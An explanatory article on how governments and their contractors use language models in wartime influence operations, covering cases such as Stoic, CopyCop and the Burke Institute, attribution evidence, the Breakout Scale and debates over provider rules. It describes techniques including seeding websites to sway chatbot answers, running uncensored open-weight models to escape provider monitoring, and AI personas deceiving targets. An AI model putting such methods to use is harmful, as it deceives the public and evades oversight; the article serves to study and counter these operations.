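# State use of language models to shape opinion in wartime

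## What counts as state use of a language model in wartime

Governments at war have long tried to shape what their own citizens, their enemies and neutral onlookers think of the fighting. Since late 2022, some of them, and firms and groups working for them, have done this partly with language models, which are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text in reply to text. In May 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned accounts operated by Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) describes how Stoic used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, many about the war in Gaza, and to invent people to post them. Days later the New York Times reported (in an article reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser) that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it, which the minister denied.

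Most of the documented cases come from four wars. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's public launch, so the war's early propaganda gives some idea of what states did without such tools. The war in Gaza began in October 2023. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, until a ceasefire on 24 June. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A ceasefire began on 8 April and broke down on 8 July, and the war had not ended by early December 2026.

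### Models, providers and the line between open and covert work

Most users reach a language model through its provider, the company that develops it and offers access to it. The provider sets a usage policy, the rules on who may use the model and for what. It can also examine customers' prompts and the model's replies, because these pass through its systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the provider can't see how it is used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an idea of how much activity this can hide. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had been using it to polish status reports on covert campaigns. The campaigns involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned of the local models because the user pasted the reports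 into ChatGPT.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion that hides who is behind it or what they want. Public diplomacy is a government's communication with foreign publics, in its own name or through disclosed agents. The difference is concealment and has little to do with truth, since a ministry can lie in its own name and someone posing as a student can post accurate casualty figures. Governments do both. Huo (2024), in *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers*, recalls that in 2009 an Israeli foreign ministry official described a team hired to post on social media in foreign languages, whose members did not have to say whom they worked for. Some researchers use "influence operation" more broadly. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* treats openness about origin as one test of whether an operation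 is acceptable, alongside the quality of its content and what it calls on people to do.

United States law draws part of this line. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, or FARA, applies to people who do political or publicity work in the country for a foreign government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they must label the material they distribute and regularly disclose the relationship, their receipts and their spending in public documents known as FARA filings. Clock Tower X, an American firm working for Israel, runs websites that the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* calls fronts. But the same article reports that every site carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. That makes the sites public diplomacy, though a hurried reader could easily mistake them for the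 sites of independent organisations.

Responsible Statecraft reported that the same firm's first contract, worth $6 million, covered websites intended to affect how chatbots such as ChatGPT frame their answers. The aim is to reach people through the model, and the state need not have used a model to write anything. LLM grooming is the usual name for publishing material so that language models will learn or cite it. It should be easiest in a data void, a subject with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever somebody has published.

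### Text, images and video

Much of what people call AI propaganda in recent wars is pictures and video. After the strikes of 28 February 2026, false footage of explosions in Tel Aviv and hits on American warships spread across social media. Some of it was old film from Ukraine or clips from video games, and some came from image and video generators. Brookings, a Washington think tank, tried to gauge the scale by counting the Community Notes, corrections that X users attach to posts, that mentioned AI. It found more than 5,000 in the first weeks of the war. They made up 7 to 8 per cent of all notes, compared with 1.5 per cent around the 2024 American election.

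These figures measure how often X users argue about AI, and they are no guide to how much text about the war came from a language model. A note that mentions AI does not prove that anyone used it, and people also dismiss real footage as fake when it is inconvenient. X's own chatbot, Grok, flagged videos of the Israeli prime minister as deepfakes, which fed rumours about his whereabouts. The search terms behind the count included "bot", "chatbot" and "llm" as well as "deepfake", so the count does not isolate images. Generated text is also harder to notice than generated images, because it lacks the visual errors, such as extra fingers, that can reveal an image as fake.

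### How close the state has to be

It helps to distinguish four degrees of state involvement. In the first, a state agency runs the campaign with its own officials, soldiers or police. In the second, a contractor runs it for a fee, as Stoic reportedly did secretly and Clock Tower X does openly. In the third, the campaign is run by an affiliated group, which has lasting ties to a government through money, staff or shared channels but no contract for that campaign. In the fourth, a sympathiser promotes the government's line unasked, either out of conviction or to earn money from platforms that pay for views.

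Work by government agencies and their contractors counts as state use under any definition, while a sympathiser's work does not, even if the government welcomes it. Affiliated groups are harder to classify because investigators can often identify the country behind an operation but not who paid for it. OpenAI tied one set of ChatGPT accounts to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. It judged that at least some of the accounts likely originated in Russia, but did not attribute them to any office of the Russian state. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) offers slightly more evidence. The activity came from Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company, which suggests that a client hired it, but the evidence does not show who the client was.

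OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. The people who used ChatGPT to promote the institute were very likely in Russia. The institute claimed an address in Israel, and a handful of real people there may have represented it at conferences. OpenAI said it could not determine how these people, the institute and the ChatGPT users were connected. Attribution, a judgement of who ran a campaign with a stated degree of confidence, often leaves such connections unresolved.

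### What a model does in a campaign

Besides writing posts, users ask language models to plan campaigns and edit internal documents. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. China was not at war, but the case shows an official's side of the work in unusual detail. A user in the Rybar-linked set had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious of that user's projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

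Campaigns use language models to draft text ranging from one-line comments to long articles. One user, probably in Russia, generated commentary on African politics that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine. News sites in several African countries published such pieces under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a Norwegian doctorate. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. Godsin is a persona, an invented person or organisation under whose name a campaign publishes its messages. Translation often matters as much as drafting. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) lists comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish from one Russian operation, Doppelganger, and long articles that an Iranian group generated and translated.

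Campaigns also use models to reply to strangers, or to reply to their own posts so that an empty page looks busy. The Burke Institute's promoters answered real users of Substack, a newsletter platform, and usually ended by asking them to follow the institute. A model can also hold a conversation with its target. The clearest example in OpenAI's February 2026 report comes from fraud rather than war. A romance scam run from Cambodia used an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed victims on to staff using ChatGPT.

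Operators also use language models for office work. One of the Burke Institute's promoters repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of posts from a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT polish their work reports and write code to automate logging in to social media. The public doesn't see this work, but using a model for it may save an operator more time than using one to write posts.

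Campaigns rarely use a model for everything. All five operations that OpenAI disrupted in early 2024 mixed model-written text with text that people had written or copied. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the Burke Institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to advertise them, so calling the whole operation "AI-generated" would misdescribe most of its content.

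### Evidence that a state used a model

Showing that a state used a language model requires evidence that a model produced the text and that the state ordered or paid for the work. A single piece of evidence rarely shows both.

A provider's account logs are the strongest evidence that a model produced a text. OpenAI saw a Rybar-linked user request seven tweets in a single prompt and then found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, but it could not confirm how the tweets got from the user to those accounts. Logs also contain what operators tell their superiors, which may be boasting. In the Chinese status reports, operators took credit for getting a dissident's X account restricted. OpenAI found that the account was restricted but could not confirm why. Text from another company's model, or from an open-weight model on a private machine, does not appear in the provider's logs.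 Outsiders cannot check the logs because they see only what the provider chooses to publish.

Operators sometimes reveal by accident that they used a language model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that some had published its models' refusal messages on social media and their own websites. Such a message is good evidence that somebody put that text through a model, though it does not identify who. The absence of these messages is little evidence that no model was used, because some operators tell the model to hide signs of its use.

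Without logs or slips, analysts examine the wording. Classifiers, programs that estimate how likely it is that a model wrote a text, sometimes flag human writing and miss machine writing, so careful users hedge. In May 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, called Stoic's comments "likely AI-generated", according to the wire story in Business Recorder. Close reading can also provide evidence. An article on the Burke Institute's site mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. This suggests machine translation from a Slavic original, but it does not show that a language model did the translating or that a government wanted it done.

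Evidence of the government's role is mostly about money. The New York Times relied on four Israeli officials and on documents from the operation. FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group, found a reference to Stoic's internet domain in the source code of several websites, Huo reported. Insiders and leaked documents can reveal who commissioned a campaign, but they may be partial or wrong, and a plan does not prove that anyone carried it out. For example, OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the Rybar-linked proposals.

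Contracts and FARA filings are firmer evidence, because the person who signs does so under penalty of perjury. According to an exhibit that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June, the firm works for the advertising group Havas, which the State of Israel engaged for a campaign in the United States against antisemitism. An attached schedule lists $4.5 million a month for digital advertising from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in all. It does not mention a language model or include any results.

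Disclosure under FARA leaves a similar gap. In August, a registered agent filed the Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) with the Justice Department's FARA unit as informational material. The filing shows that the text is part of disclosed work, but not whether a person or a model wrote it, because FARA's labeling and spending rules do not require agents to report that. The larger limit is that anyone trying to hide a campaign's sponsor has every reason not to register.

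The case against Stoic is comparatively strong because the evidence came from different sources. OpenAI had the logs, Meta had the accounts on its platforms, and the officials and documents linked the work to the ministry. On its own, OpenAI had attributed the work only to a company.

### The Breakout Scale

Proof that a campaign took place does not show whether anyone noticed it. The usual measure of that is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in a 2020 Brookings paper. It considers how many platforms the material is on, how many communities it has entered, and who has passed it on, all of which an outsider can observe from the moment a post appears. Nimmo left out aims and effects on belief because investigators seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve.

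| Category | What an observer must find |
|---|---|
| 1 | The material spreads in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It spreads in several communities across several platforms |
| 4 | It leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
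| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

OpenAI put Stoic's campaign in Category 2 because it posted on several platforms and websites but there was no evidence that people outside the network amplified it significantly. OpenAI rated the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category 3 and the Rybar-linked accounts at the top. These ratings are a company's judgements about the misuse of its own product. By 2024, Nimmo himself was the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*. The criteria are public, though, so others can check a rating against any posts that survive.

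A higher category does not always mean a bigger audience. The campaign behind the Godsin articles had one Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and several with almost none, yet OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category 4 because African news sites had published its pieces. That rating is a step above Rybar's, though Rybar had 1.4 million subscribers. Read literally, Category 6 would include even a call for violence that hardly anyone sees.

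*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but misses those that do not need wide exposure. Its example is a service that ran fake personas to promote political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, exposed the service in April 2025. Anthropic said that operations built on relationships and joining communities called for other measures. A persona that spends months winning the trust of forty people in one online group would be in Category 1, whatever those people came to believe.

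## The main views and where they disagree

Researchers broadly agree that language models have made propaganda cheaper to produce, but they disagree about how much that matters. Some argue that finding readers has always been harder than producing material. Others argue that models make it possible to run kinds of campaign that used to need too many staff. Some researchers and consultants think states can gain more by influencing chatbots' answers than by writing posts. Several of the people quoted here hold parts of more than one of these views. There is a separate dispute about whether AI companies' rules make any difference.

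### Cheaper propaganda, the same bottleneck

Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator who devised the Breakout Scale, has argued since OpenAI's first report on influence operations that the operators' main problem is distribution. In NPR's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (May 2024), he granted that models increase output and improve translation. But an operation also needs a credible way to reach people, and he thought the ones OpenAI had caught were struggling with "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". A model can't give a new account followers or a reputation, however many comments it writes. That August, after OpenAI banned accounts linked to an Iranian operation, Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* quoted him on the "big difference between an influence operation posting online and actually becoming influential".

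By October 2025 Nimmo was calling the change "evolution rather than revolution", in a conversation published as OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). He said operators fit AI into the way they already work. They still set up fake email addresses and social media accounts, but now ask ChatGPT for the posts they used to type by hand, often badly. Many had been running websites or accounts for years before they tried it. He argued that influence operations have always been people using technology to try to influence other people, and that operators with better technology still have to win over the same audience.

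In February 2026, OpenAI argued that the popularity of the posting accounts probably explained why some of one operation's generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The same model had written all of them, so the model could hardly account for the difference.

Analysts at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, reached a similar conclusion. Their report, *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), compared nine well-documented campaigns with predictions made in January 2023 by researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Those researchers had expected language models to bring more propagandists, bigger campaigns and more persuasive messages that would be harder to discover. The campaigns were producing more content, and faster, but the quality was still low and few real people engaged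 with it. They published broken text, generic website templates and even stray AI prompts.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy attribute the decline in quality to incentives. When content costs almost nothing, an operator can hand the work to a contractor or an off-the-shelf tool and settle for quantity, although a careful operator could have used the same tools to improve quality. They accept that sophisticated state campaigns still exist. They also discuss leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that claims to use AI to profile individuals and write messages tailored to them. As of November 2025, they had not yet seen compelling evidence of such a campaign in operation.

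In *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Antonio Giustozzi compares the use of AI with older Russian influence work. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, did much to weaken French influence in Africa, and Giustozzi attributes this largely to its cooperation with local media and influencers. Russia has little or no chance of such cooperation with major news organisations in Europe, and better text generators won't change that. Giustozzi also thinks that Western media make Russia look more formidable by describing its operations as hugely effective, though this does little for Russia's specific aims.

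Recorded Future, a security company, judged in *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* that AI had almost certainly improved Iran's tactics without fundamentally changing its strategy.

If these writers are right, the size of a campaign's audience should depend on who carries its messages and hardly at all on which model wrote them. Campaigns on new accounts should keep failing even as their prose improves. The successful ones should be those that reach the existing audience of a popular account, a paid influencer or a real news outlet. The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) tried this approach, using a front think tank and invented journalists. OpenAI placed the Russian one in Category 5, its highest rating so far, although the operators had used ChatGPT mostly for internal reports, according to Bot Mutiny's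 *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

Nimmo still doesn't think the operations are harmless. He told NPR that some had failed for years and then suddenly spread because nobody was watching. OpenAI has also broadened its view of what to watch. In August 2026 it said that the Burke Institute campaign's small audience mattered less than the credible-looking institution it had built, which its operators could expand later.

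### Campaigns that used to take too many people

Those who disagree argue first that volume need not come at the expense of quality. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown, grants that models can increase both, but leaves open whether the campaigns move public opinion. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, went further in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), saying that propagandists could now develop and deliver material "at a scale that we've never seen before".

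Scale matters partly because it affects detection. Older networks of fake accounts needed a lot of labour, so their operators saved effort by repeating themselves, and investigators could detect the repetition. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has made this method of detection less effective. A model can word the same claim in a thousand different ways at almost no extra cost.

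Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, tried to measure such a change. They grouped posts by subject and calculated how many words the posts in each group shared, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Posts by Russian trolls during a 2016 presidential debate averaged 0.99, mainly because so many were retweets. Posts during a 2024 debate averaged 0.27. Cho and Yoon take this as a sign that influence operations have moved from amplifying messages to generating new ones. But the 2024 posts came from a general collection of election tweets, not a known influence operation, so the gap may simply be the difference between trolls and ordinary users.

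Conversation is a bigger departure from older propaganda. A leaflet gives every reader the same argument, whereas a state can use a model to find out what a particular reader objects to and answer it. An opinion article about GoLaxy in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) warned that the line between surveillance and persuasion was disappearing. A state can put what it learns by watching someone straight into the messages it sends them. The article attributed the danger to the stealth, scale and rapid improvement of such methods.

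Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London set out to show that producing propaganda with language models no longer requires a large organisation or a commercial provider. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), Olejnik had small models play eight political personas, from far left to far right, in replies to Reddit discussions. One of the same models also graded the replies, so the whole process ran on ordinary hardware without human raters. The persona description affected the replies more than the choice of model did, which suggests that an operator would lose little by giving up the best commercial models. When the personas had to answer a counter-argument, they held to their ideology more firmly and produced more extreme content.

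Olejnik concludes that both large and small actors could now automate the production of propaganda from start to finish. The study tested whether the models stayed in character but not whether they persuaded anyone, and Olejnik relies on other people's experiments for evidence about persuasion. Olejnik also notes that the personas are more consistent than real people, so investigators could look for accounts that vary too little from one conversation to the next.

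The most ambitious version of the argument concerns what some researchers call AI swarms, in which many automated personas coordinate and adjust to whatever gets a response. So far the risk is largely theoretical. The worry is false consensus, since someone who would ignore one stranger's opinion of a ceasefire may take it more seriously when forty apparently unconnected people share it. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) describes how automated accounts could create this impression, and how operators monitor which posts do well and use them to exploit the recommendation systems that decide what people see. This answers Nimmo directly, because an operation that can do it builds its own distribution. The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives* applies the same concern to war and adds that autonomous personas make it harder to tell who is behind a message.

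The Soufan Center also questions what counts as success, since some governments may be content if people become so confused that they stop believing any source. A study that measured only whether people adopted the government's position would miss that effect.

People who fear the new methods argue that the public record contains many clumsy campaigns because investigators mostly catch the clumsy ones. In The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, called China's work with AI "interesting but not effective", though improving. But he doubted that China would use OpenAI's models if it were serious about influencing the debate. The reason, according to Olejnik, is that a covert operation that depends on someone else's servers risks exposure or a sudden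 loss of service. Small open-weight models remove that risk.

This side predicts that fake accounts will become fewer, longer-lived and more talkative, and that a handful of people will be able to run operations that once took an agency. It also expects some of the most effective campaigns to rank low on the Breakout Scale because they work inside small communities. In OpenAI's October 2025 conversation, Nimmo said that recent Chinese operations on ChatGPT were smaller than earlier ones and put more effort into each account, which fits this view. He guessed that operators had tired of losing a thousand accounts at a time.

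### Influence through chatbots' answers

Both arguments so far are only about propaganda that reaches people through posts, articles or conversations with fake personas. It may also reach them when they ask a chatbot about the war. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that this route deserves more attention.

FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) explains the process in terms of access. A chatbot answering a question about current events runs a web search and cites some of what it finds. Many Western newspapers charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. FDD cites an industry study in which 71 per cent of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar publish a great deal for free, so the chatbot's search favours them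 even if nobody has tried to manipulate it.

In FDD's test of three chatbots, 57 per cent of answers about three conflicts cited media that FDD classes as state-aligned. FDD includes Al Jazeera in that category but not the BBC, which it considers editorially independent, and much of the figure depends on that choice. FDD counted citations because it saw no agreed standard for judging bias in the answers. It acknowledges that the answers were often more balanced than the sources they cited, but argues that the citations still do harm because they lend authority to state media and send readers to it, so users who click through to check an answer end up with the most one-sided version.

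Marketing firms already sell generative engine optimisation, which means designing content so that AI systems will use it. Sellers want their products to appear when customers ask a chatbot what to buy, and a government at war can likewise want its position to appear in chatbots' answers. Clock Tower X, which works openly for Israel on websites meant to affect those answers, belongs to Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump.

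Influencing a chatbot appeals to states because the chatbot already has an audience. The Soufan Center puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 900 million. A website with no human readers could still influence people if a chatbot relied on it, which would avoid the bottleneck Nimmo describes. Even Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, who are unimpressed by the campaigns they studied, list contamination of language models among the possible long-term consequences.

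People who share this concern disagree about the cause. RUSI's commentary describes Russian experiments in large-scale LLM grooming. The Soufan Center also reports a rival explanation from researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern, who attribute chatbots' references to Pravda, a Russian network of websites, to data voids rather than deliberate manipulation.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If grooming works, publishing more propaganda should shift chatbots' answers even on well-covered subjects. If data voids are the cause, propaganda should appear mainly in answers about obscure claims or very recent events, or in less widely used languages, and reliable reporting in those areas should displace it. If FDD's explanation is right, opening a newspaper's paywalled archive to AI systems should also reduce citations of state media.

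FDD wants AI companies to compile lists of state-aligned outlets, label them and rank them lower when independent sources exist. This would give a few companies considerable influence over which governments' media people see. FDD thinks the companies could base the lists on ownership, editorial independence and press freedom, but concedes that they would still have to use some judgement.

### Whether providers' rules matter

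AI companies argue that enforcing their rules does more than remove individual users. Nimmo told OpenAI's audience that after banning an operator, the company shares information with others, exposes the operation and adjusts detection and training to catch the next one. OpenAI says that the Burke Institute's promoters used ChatGPT only for isolated posts, but that these posts led investigators to the rest of the operation. Anthropic makes a similar case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), saying that it disrupted every operation in the report, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

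Rules could also deter operators. An operator who knows that the provider may examine the logs must risk exposure or use another model, which may be worse. RUSI's commentary describes Russian users' complaints in 2025 that the domestic services GigaChat and YandexGPT gave poorer answers than Western ones, though it quotes no official on this point. Some Russian tools built on foreign technology gave answers that did not recognise the annexation of Crimea.

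Sceptics think a ban mostly sends the user to another model, and Nimmo himself gave a good example. OpenAI banned an operation in mid-2024 and blocked its attempts to return. The operation's social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks, then resumed without OpenAI's models. Months later Anthropic announced that it had caught and banned the same operation. Nimmo said OpenAI could not see where it went next. Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting suspicious conversations and the accounts and infrastructure behind them.

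Providers also have trouble recognising misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of hostile activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Exposing an operation may not stop it either. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted that after OpenAI's report, the Burke Institute issued an angry statement and its website kept publishing.

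Another complaint is that the rules restrict adversaries more than friendly governments. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so a Russian operator breaks the rules just by logging in. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says the company's mission includes disrupting "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". A company that defines the threat this way may scrutinize democracies less. American policy analysts also openly discuss what AI could do for their own side. For example, *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary from CSIS, another Washington think tank, discusses AI agents in offensive information operations.

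Defenders of the companies can point out that OpenAI banned Stoic, an Israeli firm. They can also say that OpenAI defines covert influence operations by deception, not nationality, so the definition excludes work that a government discloses, whichever side of a war that government is on. Critics can reply that open campaigning is easier for governments that can hire American firms and register them under American law.

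If rules deter and expose influence operations, banned operations should lose time or quality, and many should not return. If banned users just switch to other models, the same campaigns should soon reappear, and providers should see fewer finished posts and more fragments of work, such as status reports and project plans. If the charge of favouritism is right, providers should ban one government's contractors but not another's for comparable conduct.

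### The five disputed questions

1. Do campaigns that use language models reach more people than they otherwise would? Nimmo and Graphika expect the audience to depend on who passes the material on. Those who fear swarms expect automated personas to attract an audience by themselves. The most useful comparisons would follow one campaign before and after it adopted a model, or the same text posted by different accounts.

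2. Does a message or conversation from a model change what people think about a war, and for how long? Someone who believes that distribution is the bottleneck can accept that models persuade well, since a persuasive message still needs a reader. The claim that conversation is a new kind of weapon depends much more heavily on the answer.

3. Can a state change what chatbots say by publishing material for them to find? Citations are the easiest thing to count, but a chatbot can cite a propaganda site and still give a fair answer, or repeat the site's claims without citing it.

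4. How much use goes undetected? If the campaigns that investigators have caught are typical, their poor results are good evidence that models have changed little. If investigators caught them because they were careless, those results reveal little about the others.

5. Do the providers' rules constrain states? This depends on what a ban costs an operator who can switch to an open-weight model, and on whether providers would treat an allied government's covert campaign as they treat Russia's or Iran's.

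## Russian and Ukrainian campaigns over the war in Ukraine

Most of the evidence on how Russian campaigns about Ukraine use language models comes from OpenAI and the security company Recorded Future. OpenAI sees what its customers type into ChatGPT but often can't tell who published the result. Recorded Future studies websites and the servers behind them, and has to infer which model wrote the text. Their main cases run from March 2024 to October 2026.

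### Bad Grammar and Doppelganger

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, included two from Russia. One, Bad Grammar, was new to investigators. It operated mainly on the messaging app Telegram and targeted readers in Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States. Its operators used OpenAI's models to fix the code of a Telegram bot and to write short political comments in Russian and English, which then appeared on Telegram. OpenAI traced the operation to Russia but named no company or agency behind it.

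Doppelganger, an operation researchers already knew about, ran its own websites. People working for it used OpenAI's models to write comments in five languages for X and the humour site 9GAG, and to translate and edit articles in English and French for the websites. The models also wrote headlines and turned news articles into Facebook posts. OpenAI again said only that the operation came from Russia, but Recorded Future, writing the same month, counted it among Russia's state-sponsored operations.

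OpenAI banned the accounts and placed neither operation above Category 2 on the Breakout Scale. It found that the models had let the operators write more, and with fewer language mistakes, than they could have alone, but saw no sign that this had brought them meaningfully more readers. The models had also refused some of the operators' requests.

### CopyCop

CopyCop, which some researchers call Storm-1516, used a language model on a much larger scale. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes twelve websites that posed as American, British and French news outlets, including the Boston Times and the London Crier. By March 2024 they had published more than 19,000 articles, most of them taken from other outlets. The sources included Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French newspaper La Croix and Russia's Gazeta.ru, and the operators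 had a model translate and rewrite the articles with a political slant. New articles appeared about once an hour, so Recorded Future judged that software very likely handled part of the writing and publishing without human review.

Because the articles were not checked, more than 90 of those on one supposedly British site still contained the operators' instruction to the model to take a conservative line against the French president's policies. A "Miami Chronicle" article about NATO weapons ended with a note that the summary had a conservative tone because the user had requested one. Recorded Future concluded from such leftover text that the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models. The sites relied on Russian state media for their coverage of the war. One, posing as a New York paper, cited the news agencies RIA Novosti or TASS in more than 300 articles.

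Hardly any of these stories attracted attention, and the few that did were written by people. On 1 April 2024 the London Crier falsely reported that President Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles, for £20 million. One social media post about it had over 250,000 views within 24 hours. A week earlier the Boston Times had accused the Ukrainian government of taking delivery of cocaine during Zelensky's visit to Argentina, citing a video of a supposed phone call between drug traffickers.

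Other parts of Russia's propaganda effort then spread the stories. The Pravda network of websites, the Russian embassy in South Africa and fake accounts tied to Doppelganger shared the Highgrove story, and a journal of the Russian foreign ministry carried the cocaine story. An embassy posting under its own name is practising public diplomacy, even if it repeats a claim from a covert website, so a single false story could spread through both covert and official channels within days.

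The rewritten articles made an invented newspaper look like a working one, which was useful even if few people read them. Recorded Future later described how the operators register websites in batches and leave them idle, or filling up with machine-written news, until they need one to publish an invented scandal.

The network also recovered quickly from exposure. In a follow-up in June 2024, Recorded Future found that the operators had registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May, starting the day after the first report came out. The new sites focused on the American election and covered Ukraine less. They published rewritten news under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists, usually within 24 hours of the original, but social media users shared little of it. The operators had also become more careful, leaving fewer traces of AI in the text and moving the sites to American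 hosting companies.

By September 2025 the operation had grown again and apparently changed models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports over 300 new websites that year. They included a fake fact-checking organisation publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages new to the network. Recorded Future judged it very likely that the operators had stopped relying on commercial services and were running uncensored versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on their own servers. It based this partly on leftover text and partly on statements by the man it believes runs the network.

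That man is John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who moved to Russia in 2016. In 2024 he said publicly that he owned several of the sites and denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation. At the time, Recorded Future said only that the network was likely run from Russia and likely aligned with its government. By 2025 it thought Dougan very likely ran the network, with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and from a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. It thought the Center had probably produced most of the invented scandals, including the deepfake videos.

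The stronger judgement relies on the Washington Post and the US Treasury, which had linked Dougan to both bodies and said that the GRU helped to pay for the servers running his models. The Treasury belongs to a government that was arming Ukraine at the time, so its claims alone are not sufficient evidence. But Dougan has supplied some of the evidence himself. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were poor at amplifying Russian news and said he had asked TASS for articles to retrain one. In June he told French television that he ran his own models. None of the other Russian cases here connects a named person to a named state agency in this way.

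Running private models hid the work from the providers, but it seems to have made the text worse. Methods that remove a model's refusals can also make it less reliable at following instructions. Several CopyCop sites published the output the model produced when it failed to interpret a request. In June 2025, after Ukrainian drones struck Russian airbases, one site ran an "exclusive" about a huge planned retaliation. The article ended with the model's comments describing its own rewrite as clear and objective.

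Recorded Future still rated CopyCop's impact as significant compared with other Russian networks, and attributed this to the invented scandals and the pro-Russian influencers who spread them. Of the 35 new American websites the network had set up that year, six had carried one of its original stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only recycled news. Changing models made the operation harder for a provider to shut down, but the network still used its language model for the same work as in 2024 and drew a similarly small response.

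### Stop News and No Bell

Some of Russia's messages about Ukraine are meant for Africans. In October 2025 OpenAI banned accounts from Stop News, an operation it had first disrupted a year earlier. The operation appeared to be the work of a marketing company. Its operators pasted long Russian texts into ChatGPT and had it produce video scripts, French translations and descriptions to help people find the videos. They used another company's tool to create an artificial newsreader. The French material praised Russia's role in Africa, while separate English articles criticised Ukraine and its supporters.

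Stop News's main X account had 172 followers. Its 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared or cited them. OpenAI had originally placed the operation in Category 3 because several British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently used technical flaws to add material to the British sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the operation's rating to Category 2.

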